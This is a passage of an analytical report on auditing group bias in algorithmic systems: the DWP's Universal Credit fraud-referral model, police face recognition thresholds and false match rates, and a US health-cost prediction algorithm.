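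| Group | Comparison group | Referral ratio | Upheld ratio | Department's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | Consistent |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | Consistent |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | Inconsistent |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | Inconsistent |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | Inconsistent |
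| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | Inconsistent |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | Consistent |
| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | Consistent |

All of these 16 ratios differ significantly from 1 except the upheld ratio for non-UK nationals. Only ten of the 16 are notable, so the four-fifths rule removed some gaps from the list. For example, the model referred people aged 25 to 34 at 1.13 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, which was significant but not notable. If it referred 1% of requests from the older group, it would refer 13 more in every 10,000 requests from the younger group.

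The department advises caution about the 49.24 ratio because the sample is small. People aged 66 and over can usually get Universal Credit only through a partner or by moving from the older tax credits, and they make up just 0.1% of the data. The small sample is a good reason to doubt the exact figure, but the ratio is still significantly above 1, and sampling error would have to be enormous to explain most of it. The ratio also implies that the model referred at most about 2% of requests from people aged 35 to 44, because it can't refer more than 100% of any group. If it referred 1% of them, it referred roughly half of all requests from people aged 66 and over.

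### "Minimal concerns"

The Department for Work and Pensions doesn't expect a fraud model to refer every group equally often, because fraud is not spread evenly across all types of claim. It also points out that fraudsters lie about their circumstances. A group in the table consists of people who *said* they were 20, or single, so a high referral rate doesn't show that real 20-year-olds commit more fraud. (It can still mean more trouble for real 20-year-olds, whose honest requests resemble the invented ones.)

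The department therefore checks whether the two ratios move in the same direction. If the model refers a group more often and caseworkers uphold a larger share of those referrals, the department takes this as a sign that the model is finding real fraud. It calls this a "good" outcome, as it does when both ratios are below 1. If the ratios move in different directions, it investigates further.

By this rule, the model had a problem with people aged 45 and over, and the department admitted that it worked less well than expected for them. The department also counted the result for non-UK nationals as inconsistent. Yet it concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination or harm to legitimate claimants and that it was reasonable to keep using the model, mainly because a person makes every decision after a referral and legitimate applicants typically wait only one extra day. The department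 also found fraud 2.9 times as often in flagged requests as in a control sample, so checking the same number of requests at random would catch less fraud.

The department decided to retrain the model anyway, hoping to reduce the inconsistencies, and described this as routine maintenance. Keeping a model while trying to improve it can be sensible. But the department relied on its safeguards to conclude that harm was minimal, and it chose what to fix using the direction rule, which has a serious flaw.

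### Couples and the direction rule

The model referred couples 0.83 times as often as single claimants, and caseworkers upheld those referrals 0.24 times as often. The department counted this as a good outcome because both ratios are below 1.

Multiplying the two ratios gives 0.20. For every 10,000 requests, the model led to a fifth as many refusals among couples as among single claimants, even though it referred couples nearly as often. It seems to have over-referred couples, because if it had found the same fraud among them with the precision it achieved for single claimants, the referral ratio would have been 0.20 instead of 0.83.

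The rule goes wrong because a low upheld rate counts in the model's favour whenever the referral rate is also low. Suppose the model picked couples' requests at random, slightly less often than it referred single claimants. Caseworkers would uphold few of these referrals, both ratios would be below 1, and the department would conclude that the model was working well. The actual model's referrals as a whole were upheld 2.9 times as often as the control requests, but a quarter of 2.9 is about 0.7, so the couples it flagged may have been no more likely to be fraudulent than applicants picked at random.

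The result for people who reported an illness raises the same doubt. Their upheld ratio was 0.55, about the same as the 0.58 for people aged 55 to 65, but the department called one result good and the other a reason to retrain. The direction rule makes more sense when the referral and upheld ratios are both above 1. The model referred people aged 16 to 24 much more often than those aged 35 to 44, but its referrals of the younger group were also more likely to be right.

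### How many wrongful referrals?

The department published only ratios, so outsiders can't tell how many legitimate applicants the model referred, but its other figures allow a rough guess. It estimates that fraud and error cost at most £60 million of the £0.8 billion it paid in advances, or about 7.5%. If a similar share of the control requests was fraudulent, the model's precision would be about 22%. It would be lower if there was less fraud, and could be higher if other controls had already stopped some fraud.

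The next table assumes that the model referred 1% of each comparison group and that caseworkers upheld 20% of those referrals. A referral counts as wrongful if the caseworker approved the advance.

| Per 10,000 requests | Referrals | Upheld | Wrongful referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each comparison group | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Aged 16 to 24 | 167 | 40 | 127 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | 280 | 32 | 248 |
| Non-UK nationals | 227 | 44 | 183 |
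| Couples | 83 | 4 | 79 |
| Reported an illness | 37 | 4 | 33 |

Couples had almost as many wrongful referrals as single claimants, 79 against 80, but referring them uncovered only a fifth as much fraud. If the precision for single claimants were 10%, couples would have 0.9 times as many wrongful referrals as single claimants, and if it were 50%, almost 1.5 times as many. Most referrals of people who reported an illness were also wrong, but there were so few that this group had less than half as many wrongful referrals as other claimants.

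Couples' low upheld rate could have an innocent explanation. Suppose the model's scores are exactly right and it refers every request with at least a 5% risk of fraud. Of 100 referred single claimants, 80 have a 5% risk and 20 have an 80% risk, so caseworkers uphold 4 + 16 = 20 referrals. All 83 referred couples have a 5% risk, so caseworkers uphold about four. These numbers match the table, even though the scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, because only the single claimants include high-risk cases.

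Because its model outputs probabilities, the department could check this explanation by comparing couples and single claimants with similar scores. If caseworkers upheld both groups' referrals equally often, that would support the explanation. If they upheld far fewer of the couples' referrals, the model would be exaggerating couples' risk, which would be a definite fault. Either way, the department might ask whether a 5% risk justifies stopping someone's money, even for a day.

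### Non-UK nationals

The department was arguably too lenient about couples and too hard on its model over nationality. The model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, but their upheld ratio was 0.97, statistically indistinguishable from 1. The National Audit Office described both non-UK nationals and people aged 45 and over as "over-referred". Low upheld rates support that description for the older groups, but not for non-UK nationals, whose referrals were about as likely to lead to a refusal as those of UK nationals. The makers of COMPAS gave the same defence, and unequal base rates can produce this pattern without any fault in the model.

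Wrongful referrals are still a burden. Under the assumptions in the table, non-UK nationals had 183 wrongful referrals per 10,000 requests, compared with 80 for UK nationals. The ratio stays close to 2.3 whether precision is 10% or 50%.

The equal upheld rates are also only as reliable as the caseworkers' decisions. The department counts a referral as correct if the caseworker refused the advance, so an honest applicant who couldn't find the right document in time counts as a fraud the model caught. If this happened more often to people with foreign documents, the true precision for non-UK nationals would be lower than it appears. The department also trained the model on past outcomes, so the model could have learned to repeat such mistakes. The published figures don't show whether any of this happened.

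### What a referral costs

If a wrongful referral delays payment by only a day, even a large gap between groups might be tolerable. Requests that the department paid without a fraud check had a median delay of zero days. Those that the model flagged and a caseworker approved had a median delay of one day, the same as requests that went through the department's other fraud controls.

However, a median doesn't show how long the longest delays were. If a tenth of these applicants had waited three weeks, the median could still be one day. It also excludes everyone whose advance the caseworker refused, including anyone refused by mistake, and these people stand to lose most. The department didn't report delays separately for older applicants or non-UK nationals. Big Issue adds that the over-referred groups are more likely to have to find and provide extra evidence, which takes effort even when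 the money arrives the next day.

Human review is the department's main safeguard. Computer Weekly noted that the 2024 analysis didn't discuss automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily. Hiding the score and the source of the referral is a good way to reduce that risk. But while human review protects people from wrongful refusals, it doesn't prevent wrongful referrals, so even careful caseworkers can't remove a group gap in referrals.

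Critics also ask whether the model's benefits justify its burden. Schofield, the department's top civil servant, wrote in a letter to Parliament that caseworkers had rejected about 7,000 flagged requests in three years, which directly saved less than £5 million (*DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, 2025). That is at most about £700 per rejected request. If the model's precision was 20%, it also flagged about 28,000 requests that caseworkers then approved. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, who had earlier accused the department of a "hurt first, fix later" approach, told Trendall that the small savings make it questionable whether the tool is proportionate.

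Schofield replied to the committee that the department's controls together had prevented far more fraud than is counted in the model's direct savings. This is probably true, but it is mostly an argument for the other controls. The department didn't tell Trendall whether the model had saved more than it cost to build and run.

A coalition led by the campaign group Big Brother Watch objected more broadly to the government's anti-fraud plans, warning ministers that algorithmic detection could lead to wrongful accusations. An advances referral is milder than an accusation, since it only means that a caseworker checks the request before the department pays. The warning applies more strongly to systems that start fraud investigations or stop existing payments.

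### The gaps nobody measured

British equality law protects nine characteristics, but the department could test only age, so none of these figures concern race. The department asks claimants about other characteristics, such as ethnicity, but answering is optional. It analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of the relevant claimants have answered, and too few of the people the model flagged had done so. The department also warned that its results for nationality, couples and illness can't be used as substitutes for results on race, marriage or disability.

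The 70% rule has a sound statistical purpose, because people who answer may differ from those who don't. But it leaves the department unable to say whether the model refers Black claimants more often than white ones. Amnesty International, in evidence that Trendall quotes, argued that the department may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination" while using this to excuse itself from its legal duties. The department replies that its safeguards protect everyone, whatever their characteristics. The safeguards may well reduce the harm, but the department can't use them to find out which groups are harmed more. One way to find out would be to survey a random sample of referred claimants, with enough follow-up to get most of them to answer.

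A regulator, the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), has looked into nationality. It protects the rights that citizens of the EU and a few neighbouring countries kept in the UK after Brexit. In August 2026 it decided to take no further action (*DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). IMA staff had seen classified information from the department and were satisfied that the model doesn't use nationality, "or similar", as a risk factor. The IMA concluded that the citizens it protects were at no greater risk of disadvantage from the model.

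That is useful evidence against one kind of discrimination, but it doesn't explain the 2.27. A model that never sees nationality can still refer non-UK nationals more often if it uses something that differs between the groups, such as how long people have had a bank account. (This example is invented because the department keeps the real inputs secret.) The referral ratio also combines all non-UK nationals, so EU citizens might have a much lower ratio than the others. Or the IMA may have thought an extra check and a day's delay don't amount to a disadvantage. Its published decision doesn't show which explanation is right.

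### After the promise to retrain

The ratios above describe the model before the retraining that the department promised in July 2025. The department said it would repeat the fairness analysis afterwards, and Trendall reported in April 2026 that details of the changes would appear in an "effectiveness assessment" later that year. The permanent secretary sent the Public Accounts Committee a letter about that assessment on 10 July, and Parliament published the letter in September, according to the Department for Work and Pensions (2026) correspondence page.

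When it evaluates the retrained model, the department should report the referral and upheld rates as well as their ratios, because a ratio could improve just from referring more people in the comparison group. It should also report the results for couples, although its own rule gave it no reason to fix them.

In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, what share had been upheld, and what the rates were for each protected characteristic. The department replied that it doesn't use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and it gave no rates (Spencer and Greenwood, 2026, *Social Security Benefits*). The distinction has some merit, because the advances model sends requests to a caseworker who checks them before payment, but it left the question about group gaps unanswered.

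IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the department was testing a model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, again with staff making every decision. A review can affect someone's regular income, so a referral ratio of 2.27 could do more harm in reviews than in advances.

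## What do tests of police face recognition show about which gaps matter?

The Department for Work and Pensions published only the ratios between groups, at the settings its model was using. Testers of police face recognition have published the rates themselves at several thresholds, so outsiders can see how a gap changes when the police change the threshold. A face recognition mistake can also do more harm than a day's delay. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, describe the case of Shaun Thompson, an activist against knife crime, who says London police detained him for 30 minutes after cameras wrongly identified him.

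### Two rates and one threshold

Live face recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with those on a watchlist, which may include suspects, people subject to court orders and missing people. The software scores how similar the two faces are in each pair of images. If a score reaches the threshold, the system alerts an operator, who compares the two images and may send an officer to speak to the person.

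Testers measure two rates:

- The correct match rate is the share of people on the watchlist whom the system matches to their own picture. It equals 100% minus the false negative rate.
- The false match rate is the share of people not on the watchlist whom the system matches to somebody on it. This is the false positive rate.

Lowering the threshold raises both. The table comes from *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), in which the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, tested the software that Essex Police uses.

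| Threshold | Correct match rate | False match rate, 180,000 pictures on the watchlist | Expected false match rate, 1,800 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% | 1 in 8,300 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 1 in 19,000 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 1 in 57,000 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% | Below 1 in 100,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | None seen | Below 1 in 100,000 |

A larger watchlist produces more false matches because each extra picture is another chance for a passer-by to resemble someone on it. A list a hundredth as long produces roughly a hundredth as many false matches, while the correct match rate hardly changes.

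As with toxicity scores, a threshold chosen for one company's software doesn't carry over to another's. Essex Police once said it would set the threshold at 0.6 or above to keep false matches equal across groups. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, campaigners pointed out that this figure came from a test of a different company's software.

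### Two tests of the Essex system

Essex Police has used the Corsight system since August 2024, always at a threshold of 55, and commissioned two studies of it. In one, Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge had actors walk past police vans with live cameras. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) summarises their results for the force. In the other, the National Physical Laboratory ran the software on old recordings that it had already used to test another system.

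| | Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 188 actors | 401 actors, extras and police cadets |
| Setting | Live cameras in Chelmsford, February 2025 | Recordings of four days in London and one in Cardiff, summer 2022 |
| Correct match rate at 55 | 50.7% | 89.3% |
| Black participants compared with white | About 10 points higher | 3.2 points higher (90.8% against 87.6%) |
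| Significant difference by ethnicity? | Yes | No (p = 0.23) |

Most of the laboratory's participants walked past the cameras ten times, for a total of almost 4,000 passes. The analysts calculated a rate for each person and then compared the groups' averages, so that ten walks by one person didn't count as ten independent results.

The conditions probably explain much of the difference in overall success. The recordings come from sunny days, and the participants' watchlist pictures were taken on the same day as their walks. Even so, the correct match rate ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another in Piccadilly Circus, a wider range than between ethnic groups. More Black participants attended on the Piccadilly day than on any other, and the National Physical Laboratory acknowledges that this contributed to the gaps it measured.

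The lower success rate in Chelmsford could also have made the same underlying difference look bigger. Suppose scores for genuine matches follow a normal curve, and Black people's scores are higher than white people's by a quarter of a standard deviation. In poor conditions, where the system recognises 48% of white people, it would recognise 58% of Black people, because many scores lie close to the threshold. In good conditions, where it recognises 88% of white people, it would recognise 92% of Black people. The same score shift could therefore produce a gap of 10 points in one study and 3 or 4 in the other. If the true gap in the recordings were 4 points, a direct comparison of the laboratory's Black and white participants would have had slightly less than a 50% chance of being statistically significant.

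The laboratory's other results are another reason not to conclude much from "not significant". At a threshold of 40, the correct match rate was again 3.2 points higher for Black participants than for white participants (97.4% against 94.2%), but this time the difference between ethnic groups was significant (p = 0.043) because individual results varied less.

The gap between men was larger. At 55, the system correctly matched Black men on 94.3% of passes and white men on 86.5%. The laboratory compared all six combinations of ethnicity and gender at once and found no significant difference (p = 0.15). Comparing only Black and white men, using the laboratory's published standard errors, gives a z of about 3.1. Because these groups had the highest and lowest match rates of the six, an auditor should correct for all 15 possible pairs. With that correction, the gap is only just significant, and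 it would not be significant under a test that assumed results vary equally in every group. The two studies' results are more alike than their conclusions.

The force's outside ethics committee advised it not to ignore either study and to ask both teams why their results differed, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025). The force later wrote that it had used both studies, but it didn't explain the difference.

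### Six false matches

The system in the Cambridge study also falsely matched six people, four of them Black, although only a quarter of the participants were Black (Wilding and Booth, *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*). The researchers called this imbalance "unlikely to be due to chance alone".

If each false match had a 25% chance of involving a Black participant, the probability of four or more out of six would be

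15 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25⁵ × 0.75 + 0.25⁶ ≈ 0.038

or about 4%. That is below the usual 5%, but it's weak evidence. With one fewer Black person among the six, the probability would have been 17%. The calculation also counts only results in one direction, and doubling it to allow for both gives about 8%. A 95% interval for the true share of Black people among the misidentified runs from 22% to 96%, so it includes the 25% that equal treatment would produce. And anyone looking through six cases for a pattern could have found one by sex or age instead.

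The watchlist could also be responsible. Most false matches pair people of the same ethnicity and gender, so a watchlist with many pictures of Black people gives Black passers-by more chances of a false match.

Still, the laboratory's larger test makes the pattern more believable. At a threshold of 55, it recorded only seven false alerts, from three people, and its figures imply that one Black woman accounted for five of them. Lower thresholds produced more false alerts. At 40, the false match rate was 7.0% for Black participants, 3.3% for Asian participants and 0.3% for white participants, a highly significant difference. At 50, the difference was still significant, with false alerts on 2.7% of Black women's passes and none for white participants. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* describes a similar result for NEC's software, with a significant racial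 imbalance only at lower thresholds.

The National Physical Laboratory calls a system equitable if any significant gap is "inconsequential" for the people affected. To help judge this, it uses police guidance that false matches should usually be rarer than 1 in 1,000. At a threshold of 50 and with 18,000 pictures, Black women would have a false match rate of about 1 in 375, so the system would fail. With 1,800 pictures, their rate would be about 1 in 3,700, so it would pass, although the ratio between the groups is unchanged. This is a sensible way to take consequences into account.

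The laboratory also counts a system as equitable if the gaps aren't significant, which is how the Corsight software passed at 55. But the laboratory acknowledges that seven false alerts were too few to reveal a difference between groups. A better argument for 55 is that false matches are rare even for the worst-affected group. With Essex's typical watchlist of 2,000 pictures, the false-match rate for Black women is about 1 in 11,000, based on the laboratory's figure. That estimate is very rough because it depends on one woman, but it does relate to how often people are likely to be stopped.

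Jennings, the officer who authorises Essex's deployments, lists "no disparity" in incorrect identifications among the Cambridge results at a threshold of 55. That summary could be accurate if some of the six false matches occurred at lower thresholds, but it would still rest on very few cases.

### Who loses when one group is recognised more often

A higher correct match rate affects only people who are on the watchlist. Bland told Wilding and Booth that an offender walking past the Essex cameras is more likely to be identified if he is Black, and that this "warrants further investigation".

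Even when the system correctly recognises a wanted Black man, he can complain that the police enforce the law more strictly against him than against a white man wanted for the same offence. If 100 wanted Black people and 100 wanted white people walked past the cameras in Chelmsford, the police would find about ten more of the Black suspects. This would also be unfair to the white suspects' victims, because the police would miss more of those suspects.

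The disadvantage reverses if the watchlist contains missing people. A missing white child would then be less likely to be found than a missing Black child. Essex Police's watchlists include both suspects and people at risk, so the same gap can disadvantage different groups on the same day.

The makeup of the watchlist also matters. If the police list a disproportionate number of Black people, a higher correct match rate for them adds to the imbalance. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* says the force doesn't normally record the demographics of its watchlists, because it chooses people using crime data and intelligence. That may be a fair way to choose them, but without those records nobody can check how the makeup of a watchlist combines with the difference in match rates.

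The force responded to the Cambridge findings by asking its supplier to reduce the disparity and seeking more scientific advice. It also reviewed its past deployments and found no sign of disparity after an alert, an intervention or an arrest. The review doesn't answer Bland, because suspects the cameras missed don't appear in records of alerts. To detect such misses, the force has to repeat tests with people it knows are present.

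Essex Police also stresses that neither study found disproportionate false identification, which it describes as the main national concern. The force is right to treat false matches as the more serious error, but there is little evidence that they affect different groups equally.

Big Brother Watch (2026) argues that the least the public can expect is a system that doesn't discriminate by race, but it opposes any use of live face recognition for everyday policing, so equal rates would not satisfy it. It also cites the Cambridge researchers' finding that the deployments had no noticeable effect on crime. If that finding is right, even a small burden on passers-by is harder to justify, even if it falls equally on all groups.

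### The pause and the return to 55

Accounts of why Essex stopped using the cameras differ, partly because several things happened close together.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Cambridge researchers run the field test |
| 18 to 26 August 2025 | Three false alerts occur, and the force pauses deployments on the 26th |
| November 2025 | The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, audits the force |
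| March 2026 | Both studies appear, and the regulator reveals the pause |
| April 2026 | The force resumes deployments |

The audit can't have caused the pause. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* dates the last deployment to August and the audit to November, and ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) confirms that the force had already stopped. Jennings gives the false alerts and the Cambridge results as reasons, and both may have contributed.

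The threshold can't prevent every mistake. In one false alert, the two pictures scored 55.19, barely enough to trigger it. Another, involving a side view of a missing child, scored 75.46, far above any threshold the force was considering. Essex Police has since blamed poor-quality images for all its false alerts, but Jennings describes the picture of the child as well above the recommended file size. The force now requires larger faces in both the watchlist pictures and the live images.

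The Cambridge researchers had suggested a threshold below 55, which might narrow the gap in correct matches. In the laboratory's test, lowering the threshold from 55 to 45 reduced that gap between Black and white men from about 8 points to 5. But it also raised Black women's false match rate sixfold, so the force would have ended up with a more harmful gap in false matches.

Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, recommended against setting the threshold below 50 except in unusual circumstances, and against setting it above 55 because the system would miss more dangerous offenders. He advised that 51 was possible, but that a 1.7-point increase in correct matches might not justify a 0.23-point increase in false ones.

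Those percentages apply to very different numbers of people. After the force resumed using the system, it scanned about 353,000 faces in 22 deployments and produced 173 alerts, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. If the laboratory's rates applied, a threshold of 51 with a watchlist of 2,000 would have added about nine false alerts and three correct ones, so Taylor's caution makes sense.

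But the laboratory's rates seem too high for Essex. At those rates, the force would have recorded about 49 false alerts in the 2.59 million faces it scanned before the pause, but it recorded four. Essex's mostly white population may be part of the reason, since the laboratory found no false alerts for white participants at a threshold of 55. If the estimate of nine extra false alerts is too high by the same factor, the actual number would be less than one, and a lower threshold would look more attractive.

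The force kept 55. The company reported 57 arrests and no false matches after the return, though Essex Police lists one "incorrect intervention" at a deployment with no incorrect alerts.

### Searching 19 million photographs

Police also use face recognition after a crime. An officer searches about 19 million custody photographs on the Police National Database for a match to a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports around 25,000 of these searches a month. A trained operator and then an investigator check the possible matches, and they are supposed to find other evidence before acting.

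The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the database's software, made by Cognitec, on good-quality pictures of the same 401 people. The tests included 3,513 searches in which the right person was among about 180,000 photographs and 3,914 in which that person was absent.

| Threshold | Correct match rate (white / Asian / Black) | False match rate (white / Asian / Black) | False match rate (Black men / Black women) |
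|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 98.7% / 99.4% / 99.2% | 0.04% / 4.0% / 5.5% | 0.4% / 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 96.9% / 99.2% / 96.8% | 0.0% / 0.2% / 0.6% | 0.0% / 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.3% / 97.9% / 86.9% | None seen | None seen |

At a threshold of 0.80, almost everyone has the same chance of a correct match, but false match rates differ widely between groups. The 5.5% rate for Black people combines very different rates for men and women. At 0.90, the false matches disappear, but correct match rates differ, and Black people are recognised least often. An auditor who tested only correct matches at 0.80, or only false matches at 0.90, would have found little difference between groups.

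The gaps at 0.80 and 0.90 were both significant, but they affect different people. A false match harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect because he or she resembles the unknown person in the search picture. A missed match leaves the police without a lead, which may hurt the victim and benefit the offender.

The choice of search pictures can matter more than the software. The laboratory looked at which strangers came top of the results at a threshold of 0.7. Black women made up 37% of those strangers when the search pictures were evenly divided between groups, and 9% when the laboratory weighted the searches to resemble the people police arrest. That is still far above their share of the arrests in its data, which is about 1%. White men account for 69% of those arrests but 29% of the strangers.

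### Fewer leads

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 from earlier results of the laboratory's review. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, then reversed the decision a month later after forces complained. According to documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey, the higher threshold had greatly reduced the bias but had also cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%.

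At 25,000 searches a month, that would mean about 10,500 fewer searches with a possible match. This is a serious loss if the missing leads were good ones. But a possible match isn't necessarily correct, and neither percentage measures how many offenders the police identified. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced correct matches only from 99% to 92%. Blurred security footage may produce lower scores for genuine matches, so forces could have lost many more of them in practice. It's also possible that most of the lost leads were false. The police could have checked by following up a sample of the matches that the higher threshold removed.

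Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak reason for overriding fundamental rights. The police's better argument is that staff review every match, and police documents recorded no reports of wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. But nobody knows how many people officers had questioned after a false match.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to say which threshold they had gone back to. The Home Office did say that the software, at its current setting, finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's table, a rate that high corresponds to thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the false match gaps are large.

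The regulator, the ICO, learned of the problem only in late November 2025. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it disappointing that nobody had told the ICO earlier, even though it met regularly with the Home Office and police bodies.

The database was also using old software. Cognitec told Biometric Update that later versions had significantly less bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The Home Office decided to replace the tool rather than update it, and the National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested an algorithm from another company, Idemia, for the government's new face-matching service. In December 2025, the Home Office planned to begin operational testing of the replacement in early 2026. It said the new algorithm "can be used at settings with no significant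 demographic variation". Avoiding that variation in practice depends on the police choosing those settings and keeping them when forces ask for more leads.

The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (November 2026) announced new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog for police face recognition.

### A 10-point gap and a 5-point gap

The database's gap in false matches between Black and white people is a stronger reason to act than the Cambridge gap in correct matches, even though the Cambridge gap is nearly twice as large in percentage points.

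One reason is that false matches can draw police attention to people who have done nothing, whereas the Cambridge gap is in how often the system recognises people the police have a reason to look for. False matches can also affect far more people. If 100 of 100,000 Black passers-by are on a watchlist, raising the group's correct match rate by 10 percentage points adds ten correct alerts, but raising its false match rate by only 0.1 points adds about 100 false ones.

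The threshold determines how many false matches and missed matches the police accept. Forces using the database had tried a setting that greatly reduced the gap in false matches, then asked to return to the old one, so the gap was not simply an unavoidable property of the software. Essex faced a harder choice, since a lower threshold might have reduced the gap in correct matches but increased the gap in false matches.

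The harm from a false match also depends on what happens next. If operators rejected every false match before officers acted on it, even a 9.9% rate would waste police time but not affect members of the public. But officers sometimes act on false matches. In one case that Wilding and Booth report, software wrongly matched a man to someone else of South Asian heritage, and officers arrested him over a burglary 100 miles away, in a city where he had never been. Human review is also least reliable when two strangers look alike, and face recognition tends to select such pairs. In two of Essex's three false alerts in August 2025, people who compared the pictures afterwards also saw a strong resemblance.

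## Which harmful biases can pass every check?

In the police database tests, an auditor could use a second test to find what the first had missed. Other faults do not show up in any test an auditor is likely to run, either because the audit data contain the same fault as the classifier or because nobody has compared the people affected.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many American health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of these algorithms in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), using a large hospital's records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider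 those above the 55th.

The algorithm did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, and its predictions were well calibrated. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. Selection rates did not suggest a bias against Black patients either, who made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those who qualified automatically. The four-fifths rule would have flagged a disparity against white patients, whose selection rate was only 0.63 times that of Black patients.

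Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the scores with patients' health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes at the same score. These differences arose because the algorithm's label was cost. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, partly because they faced more obstacles to getting treatment. The algorithm correctly predicted these lower costs, but the hospital took them to mean that Black patients needed less help.

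To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated swapping healthier white patients above the 97th percentile for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. No hospital could make these swaps, because the simulation used illnesses recorded in the year the algorithm was trying to predict. The researchers got a more realistic estimate by training three new models on the same kind of data and changing only the label.

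| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in its top 3% of patients | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The last model is the most accurate of the three at predicting illness, but someone who measured accuracy by cost would say it gave up accuracy for fairness. Cofone (2025) argues in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* that many supposed trade-offs are like this, because accuracy is always relative to an outcome that somebody chose. There can still be a real choice between outcomes. The programme was partly meant to save money, so predicting cost was not unreasonable.

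Doctors did little to correct the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost. With that label, Black patients were still sicker than white patients with the same scores, but the gap was 84% smaller.

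A better label isn't always available. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes outcomes that nobody can observe, such as all the crimes a person commits, from those that somebody could measure but hasn't, such as detailed health needs. Where several labels exist, an auditor may not need much data to compare them, but the comparison can find a better label only if one is among the candidates. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, which describes a tool called AEquity, reports that 1,024 patients were enough to pick the fairest of three labels in the health-cost case.

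### Same average, different extremes

An auditor with perfect labels can still miss a fault if averaging in the chosen metric hides it. In simulated case F, none of the five metrics flagged a group whose scores were centred on the same point as the background's but more spread out. Whether the wider spread matters depends on which scores the operator acts on.

Suppose another hospital scores 1,000 seriously ill patients from each of two groups, and the two groups are equally ill. Scores are normally distributed with an average of 50 in both groups, but the standard deviation is 8 in group A and 10 in group B, because group B's patchy records add random error. Healthier patients all score below 20. The averages match, the AEG for ill patients is 0, and all three AUCs are practically 1.

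| Use of the scores | Selected from group A | Selected from group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a doctor to consider the top 45% | 444 | 456 |
| Enrol the top 3% automatically | 16 | 44 |

The wider spread barely changes the doctors' list, but it gives group B nearly three-quarters of the automatic enrolment places, although its patients are no sicker. If the scores came from a fraud model and the top 3% faced an investigation, the wider spread would harm group B instead.

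To fix this, the auditor can count how many comparable people from each group pass each threshold in use. But extreme thresholds leave few people to count. With only 200 ill patients per group, the auditor would expect about 3 from group A and 9 from group B to pass, and that difference would not be statistically significant.

### Equal by race, equal by sex

Averages can also hide a group that nobody has looked at separately. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, use an example in which a classifier flags every Black man and every white woman, and nobody else. With 100 people of each kind, the results would be:

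| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 of 100 flagged | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| White | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
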